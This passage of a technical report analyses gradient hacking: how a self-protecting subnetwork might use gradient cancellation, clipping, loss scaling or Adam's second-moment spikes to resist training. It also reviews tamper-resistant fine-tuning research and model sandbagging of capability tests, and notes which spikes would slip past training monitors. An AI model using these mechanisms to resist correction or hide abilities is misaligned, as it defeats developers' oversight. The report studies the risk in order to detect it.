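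Later work suggests that noise alone is less powerful than this. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) finds that noise acting equally in $k$ directions can trap weights by itself only when $k$ is less than 2. The typical distance from zero shrinks with one direction, holds steady with two, and grows with three or more. The pair $u$ and $v$ collapses because a single random number drives both weights. A real neuron has hundreds of weights and usually several independent sources of noise, so the loss or weight decay would have to help pull its weights toward zero. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) describes the dynamics of collapse as poorly understood, including what determines when a network collapses and to which simpler structure.

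Other evidence suggests that noise has little lasting effect. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites experiments on convolutional networks and transformers in which training that switched from high to low noise reached the same solution as training with low noise throughout. This is hard to reconcile with a strong, lasting collapse, at least in those settings.

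Adam should largely prevent multiplicative collapse. Under SGD, the pair shrinks toward zero because its noise shrinks along with its weights. Adam divides by the size of the noise, so it keeps moving both weights by about the same amount each step, and the pair wanders until the gradients are small enough for $\varepsilon$ to matter. For models trained with AdamW, the random walk and its balance with weight decay are therefore the better guide to how the pair behaves.

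### Drift where the loss is flat

Large networks can often fit their training data in many ways, and the solutions form connected regions in which the loss is equally low. Full-batch gradient descent stops when it reaches such a region, but SGD keeps moving, and its noise pushes it in a consistent direction.

Suppose the product $uv$ has to match a target of 1, but random errors in the labels shift the target at each step. If $e$ is the error of the output at that step, SGD changes the difference between the squares to

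$$(u^2 - v^2)\,(1 - \eta^2 e^2)$$

The two weights become more equal over time, although every pair with $uv = 1$ fits the true target perfectly. Among these pairs, equal weights give the lowest total curvature.

Several papers proved general versions of this result, and *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) summarises and extends them. Once the loss is low, SGD with label noise drifts towards solutions with a smaller Hessian trace (the sum of the curvatures in all directions), with or without momentum. Adam instead reduces the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries.

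This drift should work against a cancelling subnetwork. In the label-noise setting, the variance of the gradient noise is proportional to the curvature, so reducing one reduces the other. A subnetwork with large effects that cancel on average adds to that noise, so SGD would tend to replace it with a solution that fits the data equally well with smaller gradients on individual examples, if one exists nearby. Under Adam, the square root lowers the penalty on curvature concentrated in a few weights. Li and colleagues found that this helped Adam recover sparse solutions from less data in one kind of linear network, but gave it no advantage in matrix factorisation.

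The drift is slow, taking on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps. In the example with $u$ and $v$, typical errors of 0.5 halve the difference in about 28,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, but in about 280 million steps at 0.0001. Adam can be much faster on small weights, because at a learning rate of 0.0001 its random walk covers a distance of 0.02 in about 40,000 steps.

Language-model training also falls outside the conditions of the theorem for Adam. Li and colleagues assumed that $1-\beta_2$ shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.0001, $\beta_2$ would have to be extremely close to 1, not 0.95. They left out weight decay and assumed the weights are already near a minimum.

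### Detecting cancellation

Millidge was right that cancellation would be hard to spot, because ordinary gradients cancel almost completely anyway. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained language models with 14 million to 472 million weights and measured how much the gradients from different tokens opposed each other. Their measure for each weight is

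$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i g_i\right|}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

where $g_i$ is the weight's gradient from token $i$. It is 0 if all the gradients agree and 1 if they cancel completely. It was high from the start of training and reached its maximum after roughly 5,000 steps, when the loss began to fall much more slowly. From then on, an update that improved the predictions for some tokens made others worse by nearly as much. A developer who searched for weights with cancelling gradients would therefore find them throughout the network. Chance alone gives a value of about 0.99 for 10,000 independent random gradients.

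Gradients that cancel more exactly than expected by chance would be suspicious. For example, if a subnetwork balanced its gradients within each text, their sum over the text would be smaller than the gradients at individual tokens would suggest. Checking this requires a separate gradient for each token, which Mircea and colleagues considered too much computation even for their small models, so they used an approximation.

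Tracking losses takes less compute than tracking gradients. Rosenfeld and Risteski found their opposing groups by recording the loss on every training example and selecting those whose loss changed most in a single step. The same method might reveal a subnetwork that raised the loss on one group and lowered it on another, because changes in the subnetwork's strength would move the two losses in opposite directions. It would also find every natural pair of opposing groups, such as planes and birds against the sky, and someone would have to work out which pairs were harmless.

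## Large gradients that shrink later updates: clipping, loss scaling and Adam's memory

Cancellation keeps a weight's average gradient small, but two older proposals start from a very large gradient and rely on training's stabilizing methods to shrink other updates in response. Millidge's post for Conjecture suggested that a gradient hacker could make its weights so large relative to the clipping limit that changing them significantly would take very many training steps. In *Obstacles to gradient hacking*, Gao suggested that a network could increase the gradient in one place until the training software lowered its loss scale (a multiplier used in some 16-bit training) so far that gradients elsewhere rounded to zero.

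Each proposal is only a sentence or two long, and no source shows a network learning to exploit either effect. A network might also be able to exploit Adam's second-moment estimate, because it stays high for a while after a large gradient. The worked examples below are not from the literature.

### Clipping under SGD

If the gradient's norm is 100 and the clipping limit is 1, SGD moves every weight a hundredth as far as it would without clipping. At a learning rate of 0.01, the whole weight vector moves at most 0.01 per step, so a weight of 1,000 needs at least 100,000 steps to reach zero.

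Clipping protects a large weight but not necessarily the circuit it belongs to. Suppose a signal passes through two weights, $u = 1{,}000$ and $v = 0.001$, and the loss has a slope of 1 with respect to their product. The gradient is 0.001 for $u$ and 1,000 for $v$. After clipping to a norm of 1, $v$ gets almost the whole update, and SGD brings it to zero in ten steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. If both weights were 1, removing the signal would take more than 10,000 steps. Large weights therefore protect a circuit only where no small trainable weight compensates for their size, for instance just before a normalisation layer.

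A subnetwork could also keep its own weights ordinary and cause a large gradient in other weights. But clipping preserves the gradient's direction, so the weights with the large gradient get nearly all of the clipped update. If those weights have a total norm of 1, SGD could remove them in about 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. They would last longer if their gradients changed sign from batch to batch, but then the whole model would keep learning a hundred times too slowly, and its developers would notice.

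### Clipping under Adam

Under Adam, a constant reduction cancels out, so clipping affects the updates only when it is stronger on some steps than on others.

A selective version could still work, though neither post describes one. Suppose a tenth of the batches in a fine-tuning run contain examples that would change the subnetwork, and the network produces a gradient 100 times the clipping limit on only those batches. Clipping then shrinks their useful gradients to a hundredth of their size. The other batches keep Adam's divisor at its normal level, so Adam does not cancel the reduction. If every batch contained such examples, the reduction would be constant and Adam would cancel it. The method would therefore fail in most pre-training, because a batch of tens of millions of tokens contains almost every kind of example.

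The large gradient would still change the weights that produce it. If those weights receive a gradient on only one batch in ten, always with the same sign, Adam with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ moves them by about 3 learning rates each time. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight of 0.02 would take roughly 640 such batches to reach zero, more than a short fine-tuning run contains. So selective clipping could work for a while in fine-tuning with small batches, provided the network could already tell the two kinds of batch apart and produce the large gradients.

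### Loss scaling

The FP16 format rounds numbers below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ to zero, and its largest finite number is 65,504. Many gradients are too small for this format, so training software multiplies the loss by a scale $S$ before backpropagation, which multiplies every gradient by $S$. The software then divides the gradients by $S$ in 32-bit arithmetic before the optimizer uses them.

Dynamic loss scaling adjusts $S$ during training. PyTorch starts $S$ at 65,536 by default. If any gradient overflows, it skips the update and halves $S$. After 2,000 consecutive steps without an overflow, it doubles $S$.

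Gao's idea is to cause overflows until the loss scale $S$ is so low that the subnetwork's gradients round to exactly zero, which even Adam cannot rescale. To erase a gradient of $10^{-6}$, $S$ must fall below about 0.03. At that scale, only a gradient above roughly 2 million causes an overflow, and $S$ rises again if the overflows stop. In general, the largest gradient must be more than a trillion times the one being erased, because FP16 covers a range of about that size.

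The method's one advantage is that the software skips any update that overflows, so the huge gradient never changes the weights that produced it. The loss would therefore never correct a circuit that was active only during overflows, although weight decay would still shrink its weights on the other steps. One overflow every 2,000 steps is enough to keep $S$ low.

A network might try to make every batch with a certain kind of example overflow, so that training never learned from those examples. But if large finite gradients cause the overflows, they stop once $S$ is low enough. If the network produced infinite values at every scale, $S$ would keep falling until most of the model's gradients rounded to zero. Some training frameworks stop the run when $S$ reaches a set minimum.

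Most large runs no longer have this opening, because BF16's wider range makes loss scaling unnecessary. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used typical settings for the six open language models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), running the forward and backward passes in BF16 and combining gradients across machines in 32-bit arithmetic. Reinforcement learning may be an exception. Nazemi and colleagues found that FP16 converged faster there than ordinary BF16, and developers who switch back to FP16 will probably need loss scaling again.

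### How long a spike stays in Adam's averages

Suppose a weight's gradient usually has size 1 and its second-moment estimate has settled at 1. A single gradient of size $s$ raises the estimate to

$$v_0 = \beta_2 + (1-\beta_2)\,s^2$$

and after $t$ more ordinary steps it has fallen to

$$v_t = 1 + (v_0 - 1)\,\beta_2^{\,t}$$

Adam divides each step by $\sqrt{v_t}$. The table gives the effects of one gradient 100 times the usual size, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$.

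| Effect of the spike | β₂ = 0.999 | β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor by which it cuts the next ordinary updates | 3.3 | 22 |
| Steps until updates return to 90% of their usual size | about 3,750 | about 150 |
| Total progress lost, in ordinary steps | about 1,540 | about 96 |
| Distance the spike itself moves the weight, in learning rates | about 30 | about 5.8 |

With the lower $\beta_2$, a spike shrinks later updates much more, but the weight loses far less progress because the estimate recovers so quickly. DeepSeek-V4 and K2-Horizon both use 0.95. At that setting, slowing a weight's drift to a third of its usual rate throughout training would take a hundredfold spike about every 140 steps, or about 3,000 spikes over the 420,000 steps of DeepSeek's smaller model. Spikes that frequent act much like persistent noise, which also slows drift under Adam.

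Adam keeps a separate second-moment estimate for each weight, so a gradient spike shrinks later updates only for the weights that receive it. The spike also pushes those weights through momentum. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, this push is larger than the drift the spike prevents, unless the weight was already moving steadily by more than about 2% of the learning rate per step. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the threshold is about 6%.

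Two consecutive spikes of opposite sign would avoid most of this push. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the pair moves the weight by less than one learning rate in total and cuts later updates by a factor of 4.6. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the net movement is only about 0.03 learning rates, and later updates shrink by a factor of 31. To do this, a network would need precise control over its errors, as in Redwood's hand-built memory, for every weight it protected.

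The delay in Adam's second-moment estimate can also make updates too large. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) showed this on a one-dimensional quadratic loss. As the gradient shrank, the second-moment estimate shrank too, until Adam's steps became large enough to be unstable. The gradient then began to grow, but the estimate kept falling because old values still dominated it. With $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the instability began at step 782, but the estimate started to rise only at step 845, after the loss had spiked.

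The same pattern appeared in larger networks, including a language model with 187 million weights, and a lower $\beta_2$ consistently reduced the number of spikes. A subnetwork that caused a spike and then kept its gradients near zero would therefore lose its protection, and any steep penalty around its weights could become unstable.

Although Muon has no second-moment estimate, a gradient spike can still weaken updates along other directions in the same matrix. Suppose a matrix's momentum has 1,000 directions of equal strength, and a spike along one more direction raises the momentum's norm to 100 times its usual value. The standard five-round approximation then gives the other directions only about 15% of a full step. With a momentum coefficient of 0.95, they return to roughly full strength within about 30 steps. For most of that time, Muon would also take full steps along the spike's direction.

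### The limit that clipping sets

Because clipping comes first, it limits how large a spike can be when it reaches the second-moment estimate. Suppose all gradients are usually of similar size, and a subnetwork has a fraction $p$ of the weights. It normally contributes $\sqrt{p}$ of the total norm. If the clipping limit is $r$ times the usual norm, the subnetwork can raise its gradients after clipping by a factor of at most

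$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{p}}$$

If the clipping limit equals the usual gradient norm, a subnetwork with 1% of the weights can raise its gradients at most tenfold. With Adam's $\beta_2$ at 0.999, one such increase slows the subnetwork's later updates by only about 5%.

The clipping limit is often well above the usual gradient norm. In *CAST*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 19 billion weights under ten clipping rules. With ordinary norm clipping at 1, the median norm after learning-rate warmup was 0.154, so the limit was about 6.5 times the median. K2-Horizon's largest model, with 375 billion weights, also had a limit of 1, and clipping affected only about 1.5% of steps in the first phase of pre-training and 0.5% in the second.

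| Share of weights | Limit relative to usual norm | Largest spike | Cut in later updates, β₂ = 0.999 | Cut, β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 times | 1.05 | 2.4 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100 times | 3.3 | 22 |
| 1% | 6.5 | 65 times | 2.3 | 15 |
| 0.01% | 6.5 | 650 times | 21 | 145 |

Norm clipping thus restricts a large subnetwork quite tightly and a small one hardly at all. But for large spikes, the delay grows only logarithmically with the spike's size, because Adam's squared-gradient estimate decays exponentially. At $\beta_2 = 0.95$, making a large spike ten times larger delays the weight's progress by only about 90 more steps.

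Newer methods clip gradients separately for smaller groups of weights. *AdaGC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single global limit misses spikes confined to one part of the model, and that the right limit usually falls during training. Its rule clips each weight matrix's gradient when the norm is more than a few percent above a running average of that matrix's past gradient norms. A subnetwork that filled a whole matrix could hardly raise its gradients under this rule, but one with 1% of the matrix's weights could still raise them about tenfold.

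*SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an optimizer that clips each weight's gradient separately. It clips any gradient whose square is more than 5,000 times its second-moment estimate, which limits a spike to about 71 times the usual size. It also resets both of Adam's averages every 500 steps, then warms up the learning rate over 150 steps. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, one spike could cut later updates by at most a factor of about 2.4, and the effect would end at the next reset. The survey *Evolution of Optimization Methods* (2026) describes a successor, Stable-SPAM, that also rescales each layer's gradient according to its past norms.

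### Spikes that happen by accident

Large gradients are common in ordinary training. Huang and colleagues monitored language models with 60 million to 1 billion weights over their first 1,000 steps and counted gradients more than 50 times their average size. These appeared in every type of layer, most often in the normalisation layers, and some were up to 1,000 times the typical size. Setting these large gradients to zero improved a small model's final performance.

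Their causes include bad data, hardware faults, low numerical precision and optimizer settings, according to Wang and colleagues. *MSign* (Ren, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied sudden gradient explosions in a model with 5 million weights. Before each explosion, a few directions came to dominate the weight matrices, and neighbouring layers increasingly amplified the same directions.

The evidence on which clipping rule works best is mixed. *ZClip* (2025) clips gradients that are unusually large compared with recent ones. In its test on a model with 1 billion weights, training diverged early both without clipping and with a fixed limit of 1, but stayed stable with ZClip. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, training with the fixed limit did not diverge, and the largest gradient norm before clipping was 15, compared with 919 under ZClip. They ran each method only once, so a single bad batch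 could explain the 919.

Developers often respond to a loss spike by going back to an earlier checkpoint. According to *COPUS* (2026), Google's PaLM had roughly 20 spikes during training, and its developers restarted about 100 steps before each one and skipped the batches that seemed to trigger it. For K2-Horizon's largest model, the final training history contains 154 spikes, and another 222 occurred on branches the team abandoned. Returning to a checkpoint also restores Adam's averages from before the spike, which removes any protection against later updates that the spike had created. The K2 team discarded the optimizer's state between the two phases of pre-training, which would have the same effect.

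However, a rollback doesn't necessarily remove the cause of a spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that in small models with frequent, brief spikes, skipping the triggering batches and restoring the optimizer's state only postponed the next spike. The paper concluded that the weights or the optimizer's state were partly responsible. K2-Horizon's largest model had a similar problem near step 199,540. Five of the six restarted runs that reached this point spiked again there, and the team got past it only by going back to step 196,000. New spikes then followed within a few hundred steps. A subnetwork that caused spikes would also survive a rollback if it was already present in the checkpoint.

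### What training logs would show

Millidge expected clipping to be easy to monitor, and thought constant clipping of the same weights could be a warning sign. Norm clipping scales every weight's gradient by the same factor, so finding which matrix caused the clipping would require a separate norm for each one. But developers routinely log the total norm, how often clipping occurs and the training loss. A subnetwork that kept the norm at 100 times the limit would stand out in a run like K2-Horizon's, where clipping affected at most 1.5% of steps. An FP16 run would also show a falling loss scale and repeated skipped steps.

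A small subnetwork that inflated only its own second-moment estimates would be much harder to find. If 0.01% of the weights received gradients 100 times their usual size, the total norm would rise by only about 41%. In Li and colleagues' run with ordinary clipping, 1% of steps had a norm about three times the median or more, so a 41% rise would look normal. The spike might also be hard to notice in the loss, since Huang and colleagues found that even very large gradient spikes often came with loss bumps that were easy to overlook.

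K2-Horizon's automatic monitor checked only the training loss, every 30 minutes, and restarted the run after a large, sustained rise. The team also tested whether the total gradient norm could predict loss spikes. It helped predict them only in the last ten steps before a spike, which may already have been part of the spike.

Developers could detect a local spike with little extra computation by comparing each weight's gradient with its second-moment estimate, as SPAM does at every step. This check would also flag the many accidental spikes. Developers would have more reason for suspicion if the same small group of weights spiked every hundred steps or so, or received pairs of large gradients with opposite signs.

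## Language models trained to resist fine-tuning, and how far the resistance depends on the optimizer

Developers who publish a model's weights lose control over how other people train it, so some researchers have looked for weights that fine-tuning cannot easily change, to keep a safeguard in place. Their work is the closest large-scale test of whether a network can resist its optimizer. However, the researchers choose the weights with full access to the network, whereas a self-protecting subnetwork would have to reach such weights during an ordinary training run.

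### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as one that scrambles the model's internal representations of hazardous biology. It then repeats this loop, 750 times for the safeguards on hazardous knowledge:

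1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as someone trying to remove the safeguard would.
2. Measure how well the safeguard has held at several points along that run.
3. Compute the gradient of this measure at the fine-tuned weights, and apply it to the original weights.
4. In the same update, add a gradient that preserves the model's other abilities.

If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $A(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $A$, TAR minimises

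$$\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\, L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is low when the safeguard has survived and $L_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is low when the other abilities have.

In the third step, TAR treats the fine-tuning as if it had added a fixed amount to each weight. This approximation ignores how different starting weights would have changed the run, but backpropagating through the whole run, as Pope did, would take far too much memory for a model with 8 billion weights.

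The choice of $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ made a large difference. When TAR trained the model to maximise the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps, but the loss stayed low later in the run. Maximising the entropy of the model's predictions (how evenly probability is spread over all possible next tokens) worked better and eventually disrupted the whole simulated run.

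Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, on which random guessing scores 25%. They fine-tuned the protected models in up to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps, varying the data, optimizer, learning rate, schedule and batch size. The simulated runs had all used AdamW without warmup, but the test runs also included SGD with momentum and two other optimizers. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column shows the most resistant of four other methods for each subject.

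| Subject | No safeguard | TAR, before fine-tuning | TAR, average after fine-tuning | Best other method, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 |

The protection lowered scores on questions about other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR was much less effective at protecting a model's refusals of harmful requests. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% with ordinary refusal training.

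Unlike Pope's network, the TAR models could still learn. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised one model's accuracy in economics from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. This selective resistance is closer to what a gradient hacker would need than a complete inability to learn.

But TAR's resistance depended on the attacks simulated during training. Longer simulated runs gave longer protection. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried leaving out one kind of simulated attack, which trained on general data first and hazardous data second. Without it, average biosecurity accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 35.2% to 44.9%, and accuracy after attacks of that kind rose from 29.7% to 58.7%.

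### How much resistance remained under other settings

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of Tamirisa and colleagues' fine-tuning runs five times each, changing only the random seed. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these runs failed completely and that the third reached about 45% on biosecurity. In the repeats, the best result for each run was above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

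The seed determines the order of the training data. Tamirisa and colleagues later found a software fault that had overridden their seeds, so their tests had used only data orders that also occurred in the simulated runs. Some of the original resistance therefore seems to have depended on the exact order of the minibatches. With the fault corrected, the protection held consistently for 500 steps in nearly all their tests but varied at 1,000 steps, the length Qi and colleagues used. The figures in the table come from the corrected tests.

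The learning-rate schedule mattered even more. With a schedule that TAR had not simulated, fine-tuning restored most of the biosecurity score every time, whereas with the original schedule it sometimes failed to. Running the same fine-tuning with a widely used implementation also made the protection fail more consistently.

Qi and colleagues traced the resistance to the first few steps of fine-tuning. In the runs that TAR withstood, the gradients in those steps were extremely large and the loss spiked. Under the new schedule, the early updates were smaller and the spike mostly disappeared. They concluded that TAR may depend on fine-tuning being unstable at the start, and suspected that the large gradients were changing the weights enough to cause damage.

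A likely explanation is that TAR had moved the model into a region where the loss curves so sharply that steps of ordinary length overshot. The resistance would then come from the stability limit on curvature, which would explain why the schedule mattered. Large gradients alone would not produce it under AdamW, whose first step is the same length however large the gradient is.

Adam's running average of squared gradients could also have prolonged the effect, though neither study tested this. Suppose the first five gradients are 100 times the usual size and $\beta_2$ is 0.999. By this report's own calculation, Adam's updates would still be about a ninth of their usual size at step 500. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, they would be back to normal by about step 200.

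TAR had also damaged the model more than its first evaluation showed. Qi and colleagues found that the model's score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test. Fine-tuning on data without hazardous material restored much of the biosecurity score too, so the knowledge was still in the weights. The economics experiment did not have this effect, perhaps because its learning rate was much lower.

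In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared TAR with other defences at five learning rates, counting the steps until a model scored 60% on the biosecurity questions. The table shows three of the five rates. ELM removes knowledge from a model but makes no special provision against fine-tuning.

| Model | Lowest rate | Second-highest rate | Highest rate |
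|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| TAR | Not reached in 510 | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance | Not tested | Not reached in 510 | 126 |

Fine-tuning was about three times slower with TAR than with ELM at the two higher learning rates, and the difference was much larger at the lowest. TAR did resist fine-tuning, then, but a short run would still overcome it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also argues that such defences are weak.

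### Slowing training through curvature

Rosati and colleagues set out to explain why any of these defences slow training. Let $L$ be a bound on how steeply the loss can curve, which is at least as large as the sharpness. Let $d$ be the distance from the starting weights to a minimum. For a smooth convex loss, the best possible method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to get within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss after

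$$k \ge d\,\sqrt{\frac{2L}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps. A defender could try to increase $d$, but a pre-trained model usually starts close to good weights for a new task. A defender could also look for a high-loss minimum that traps the optimizer, but such minima are rare in deep networks and hard to find. That leaves curvature, and making $L$ 100 times larger multiplies the guaranteed number of steps by about 10.

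The SpecDef paper proves that the sharpness of a network's loss has a lower bound that grows with the largest singular value of a weight matrix inside the network, provided the neighbouring layers line up with that matrix well enough. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a factor $\alpha$ and inserts an extra layer next to each of those layers to cancel the change. The network computes the same function as before, but its loss is much sharper.

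This also affects Adam. If a signal passes through two weights, $u$ and then $v$, replacing $u$ by $\alpha u$ and $v$ by $v/\alpha$ leaves the product $uv$ unchanged. However, an Adam step of size $\eta$ in the second weight then changes the product by $\eta\alpha u$ instead of $\eta u$. To avoid overshooting, the learning rate has to fall by a factor of $\alpha$, so every other weight in the network learns $\alpha$ times more slowly. SpecDef thus makes training unstable by increasing the exposure that a small trainable multiplier creates.

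With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, every attempt to restore the biosecurity knowledge diverged within about 20 steps, at all five learning rates. Scores on common benchmarks changed by no more than one percentage point, even with $\alpha$ at a billion. Smaller values could backfire. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful answers at the lowest learning rate, $\alpha = 1{,}000$ cut the average run from 293 steps to 33. Some of these runs diverged, but the average final harmfulness score was still above the target.

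They also tried three optimizers that adapt to the shape of the loss.

- Muon coped best. On average, $\alpha = 1{,}000$ even made it faster, but every run diverged at 100,000.
- AdaHessian, which estimates the diagonal of the Hessian, diverged in every run at 10,000.
- Sophia, which also uses a rough estimate of that diagonal, diverged in every run at 1,000.

Exact second-order information would in principle remove the problem, but these optimizers only approximate it. Muon's updates have a fixed size, which is probably still too large for a matrix next to a stretched one. The earlier defences, including TAR, were much easier to undo with these optimizers than SpecDef was.

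SpecDef nevertheless offers little security against an informed attacker. Rosati and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, unlimited control over curvature has to come from the weight matrices. They also proved that an attacker can reduce a largest singular value of $M$ to $M^{1/k}$ by making the model about $k$ times larger. If $M$ is a million, tripling the model's size reduces it to 100. For a small language model with every layer protected, restoring normal training took about 4 times the parameters at $\alpha = 10^5$ and 10 times at $10^7$. They concluded that slowing training can help prevent accidental loss of a safeguard but cannot guarantee security.

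This limit matters less for gradient hacking, because a self-protecting subnetwork might not face an attacker who rewrites the network. Reaching such weights would be a bigger problem. SpecDef jumps to them in a single edit, but a network in training would have to pass through steeper and steeper regions of the loss landscape, where plain gradient descent cannot stay. The protection also blocks all learning, and anyone who checked the singular values would find it.

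### From tamper resistance to gradient hacking

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* uses TAR's failures as evidence about gradient hacking. The developer in its example fine-tunes a model on questions with known answers, then tests it on similar ones to find the upper limit of its dangerous abilities, which the model hides so that it will be deployed. The argument has four steps:

1. TAR searches directly for weights that resist fine-tuning, with full control of the optimizer and data.
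2. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo its protection, so either no resistant weights exist or TAR cannot find them.
3. A gradient hacker can only act through the model's internal representations and outputs. A developer can use those too, and can also change the training process.
4. Resisting fine-tuning should therefore be harder for a gradient hacker than for TAR's developers.

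The post limits this conclusion to supervised fine-tuning of models at about human level. It claims only that gradient hacking in this setting would be unlikely to arise by chance and hard even for a model that was trying to do it.

The second step relies heavily on one method, TAR, and the post acknowledges that tamper-resistance methods may still be immature. TAR uses approximate gradients and simulates only 64 steps at a time, and longer simulations gave better protection. SpecDef, published shortly before the post, is a stronger objection. It shows that weights which resist standard fine-tuning exist, at least in a network with a few added layers, and that TAR did not find them. But those weights would not help the model in the post, because if fine-tuning diverged, the developer would know that the test had failed and would not mistake the result for low ability.

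Resistance might also form earlier. TAR starts from a finished model, whereas a network that pursues its own goals could appear during pre-training and have hundreds of thousands of steps in which to develop protection. The post considers *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered the pre-training data to build in a safeguard that lasts much longer. In the comparison by Rosati and colleagues, this model started with a higher biosecurity score than TAR's, at 41% against 29%, and still took about twice as long to reach 60% at the highest learning rate. (Its unfiltered counterpart could not learn at the lower rates, so the two models are not strictly comparable.)

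According to the post, filtering data is probably not a plausible way for a goal-directed subnetwork to arise. More fundamentally, a model that never saw the material has to learn it from the fine-tuning data, which takes longer than recovering something it already knows. The developer in the post wants to measure abilities the model already has, so if fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability that is absent, the measurement is correct.

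The third step compares the means correctly, but the two tasks differ. TAR has to withstand any fine-tuning run an attacker might choose, whereas a gradient hacker only has to survive the run its developers carry out, and it might be able to guess the settings. TAR did best when the data order and schedule matched its simulations, so a model that could predict those details would have an easier task than TAR. On the other hand, TAR's developers could accept a model that had lost most of its mathematical ability. A subnetwork that did such damage during pre-training would raise the training loss, and gradient descent would act against it.

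Readers of the post disagreed about whether training can always be reversed. One cited a conjecture that SGD with suitable settings approximates Bayesian learning, in which enough contrary evidence can undo any change. Resistance would then be very difficult, since a model in supervised training does not control its evidence, but the commenter called this an intuition and not a proof. Another replied that SGD with momentum behaves more like a cooling material, which can settle into a state that is hard to leave. They also asked how a loss function could make a network "un-grok" modular addition, and pointed out that reversing training would also mean reversing weight decay.

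The more practical objection was that a model that influenced its own reinforcement learning might create a backdoor, a behaviour with a rare trigger, which later fine-tuning might not remove unless the developers knew the trigger. This is plausible, since fine-tuning hardly changes a circuit that is inactive during training. It is less of a threat to the test in the post, because the fine-tuning data there require the hidden ability directly. A third reader expected gradient hacking under supervised fine-tuning to be extremely difficult, but thought that exploration hacking might first put a model in a state that later training could not change.

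### Testing models for resistance

TAR is only indirect evidence of what a model could do itself, because developers create the resistance from outside. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, proposed in 2024 to test directly whether models can resist fine-tuning. A capable model might sandbag such a test, deliberately underperforming by letting the training succeed. A failure to resist would then be weak evidence of what the model could do when its goals were at stake.

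Whether models can resist fine-tuning already affects arguments for deploying them. One safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) covers "untrusted monitoring", in which a possibly deceptive model checks another model's work. The safety case uses supervised fine-tuning to find the upper limit of a model's ability to recognise its own outputs. According to *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, the case still lacked an argument that the model could not gradient hack that fine-tuning.

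Tamper-resistance methods could be useful for research even if they fail as security. The post suggests using them to deliberately build models that resist training, so that researchers can study the behaviour. Researchers could also use such models to check whether a test for resistance works, since a test that missed a TAR model would be unlikely to catch a gradient hacker. The tests would need to cover several seeds, learning rates, schedules and optimizers, because TAR's protection could hold under one combination and fail under another.
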